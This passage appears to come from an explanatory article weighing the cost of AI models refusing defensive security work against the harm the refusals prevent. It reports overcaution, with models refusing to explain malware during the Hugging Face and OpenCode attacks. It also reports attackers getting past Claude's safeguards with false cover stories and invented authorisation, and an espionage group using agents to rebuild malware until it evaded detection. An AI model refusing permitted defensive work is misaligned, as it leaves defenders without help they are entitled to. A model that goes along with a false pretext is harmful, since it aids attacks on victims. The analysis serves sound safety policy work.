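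The evidence that a model refused to help defenders is weaker for OpenCode, an AI coding platform. In October 2026, an autonomous agent attacked it for at least 48 hours. The attackers got into accounts belonging to 1.4% of its users, some of whom lost as much as $1,700. Forlini writes that "the same thing happened" there as at Hugging Face, where a closed model had refused to help with the defence. But the public statements from OpenCode that Forlini cites concern the attack and its victims, so the evidence of a refusal there comes from a press report, whereas Hugging Face described its own experience.

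### What refusals cost incident responders

Bianco uses the term "safety penalty" for the time defenders lose when safeguards block legitimate work. If a model refuses to explain a piece of malware, an analyst has to examine it by hand, possibly while the attack continues. Bianco advises security teams to record how often their models refuse, and either to keep another model ready or to use one that doesn't refuse. Hugging Face similarly recommends that, before an attack occurs, organisations test a model they can run on their own computers.

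The advice is sensible, but some organisations can follow it more easily than others. Bianco points out that hosting open-weight models is Hugging Face's business. A hospital with two security staff may have neither the hardware nor the expertise to run one.

Bianco also claims that attackers face no such penalty. That is true of attackers who run an unrestricted model, but the attackers in Anthropic's reports chose Claude. Some had to invent a cover story, and Anthropic banned their accounts when it found them. The article includes no measurements of the time either side loses, so it can't show that refusals slow defenders more than attackers.

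Security researchers have made similar complaints. Even vetted users can get a full answer one day and a refusal the next, according to *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report that draws partly on TechCrunch. An employee of a company that makes smartphone components complained that the model stops working as soon as it detects a security task.

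Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, argued that it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. A suspected vulnerability may turn out to be unreachable in practice. A safeguard that lets people look for flaws but blocks exploits, as Anthropic's now does for ordinary users of Fable, would therefore still stop some defensive work. Other researchers told reporters that the safeguards hardly affected them, because they used AI only for preparation, such as understanding unfamiliar code.

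### The case for accepting some false refusals

Developers have responded mainly by offering vetted access. According to Antipov, Anthropic says its programme lets it block ransomware and mass data theft without cutting researchers off from dual-use work. OpenAI bases access on a user's identity, organisation and type of work. Neither programme removes every restriction, and a company that hasn't applied before an attack may not have time to apply during it. Hugging Face wrote that its own experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

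Developers also have a good reason not to take users at their word. Campbell and colleagues treat the extra refusals after claims of authorisation as a failure, but the espionage group in the 2025 case falsely claimed authorisation. In the student contest, only about 6% of requests included such a claim. Suppose that other defenders behave like the students and that 30% of attackers' requests include one, which is an invented figure. A claim would then make the odds that a request came from an attacker about five times higher, so even a defender's truthful claim could reasonably make a model more suspicious.

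Whether a false refusal is worth its cost depends on what the refusals prevent. A developer should refuse a kind of request if

p × s × H > (1 − p) × C

where p is the share of such requests that come from attackers, H is the harm an attacker does with the help, s is the share of that harm that a refusal prevents, and C is the cost of refusing a legitimate user.

Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker whose victims would lose 10,000 hours of work, and a defender who is wrongly refused loses one hour. If refusing prevents half of the harm, it saves victims an average of five hours per request and defenders lose about one, so the developer should refuse. If attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere and refusing prevents only 5% of the harm, it saves victims half an hour per request and defenders still lose about one, so the developer should answer.

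As open-weight models improve, s should fall for most requests, and the case for false refusals will weaken. For now, s probably isn't close to zero. Anthropic found criminals stealing API keys and reselling access to Claude, which they would have little reason to do if free models served them equally well. But part of the appeal may be the free computing power rather than Claude's abilities.

Developers could also reduce C by treating some kinds of defensive work more leniently. Reading the log of a past attack seems a good candidate, and the models in the student contest refused no requests for log analysis. Malware analysis is harder to treat leniently. The Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware, then to find what had triggered the detection and rebuild the program. A defender who asks why a security product flags a file may need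 the same analysis.
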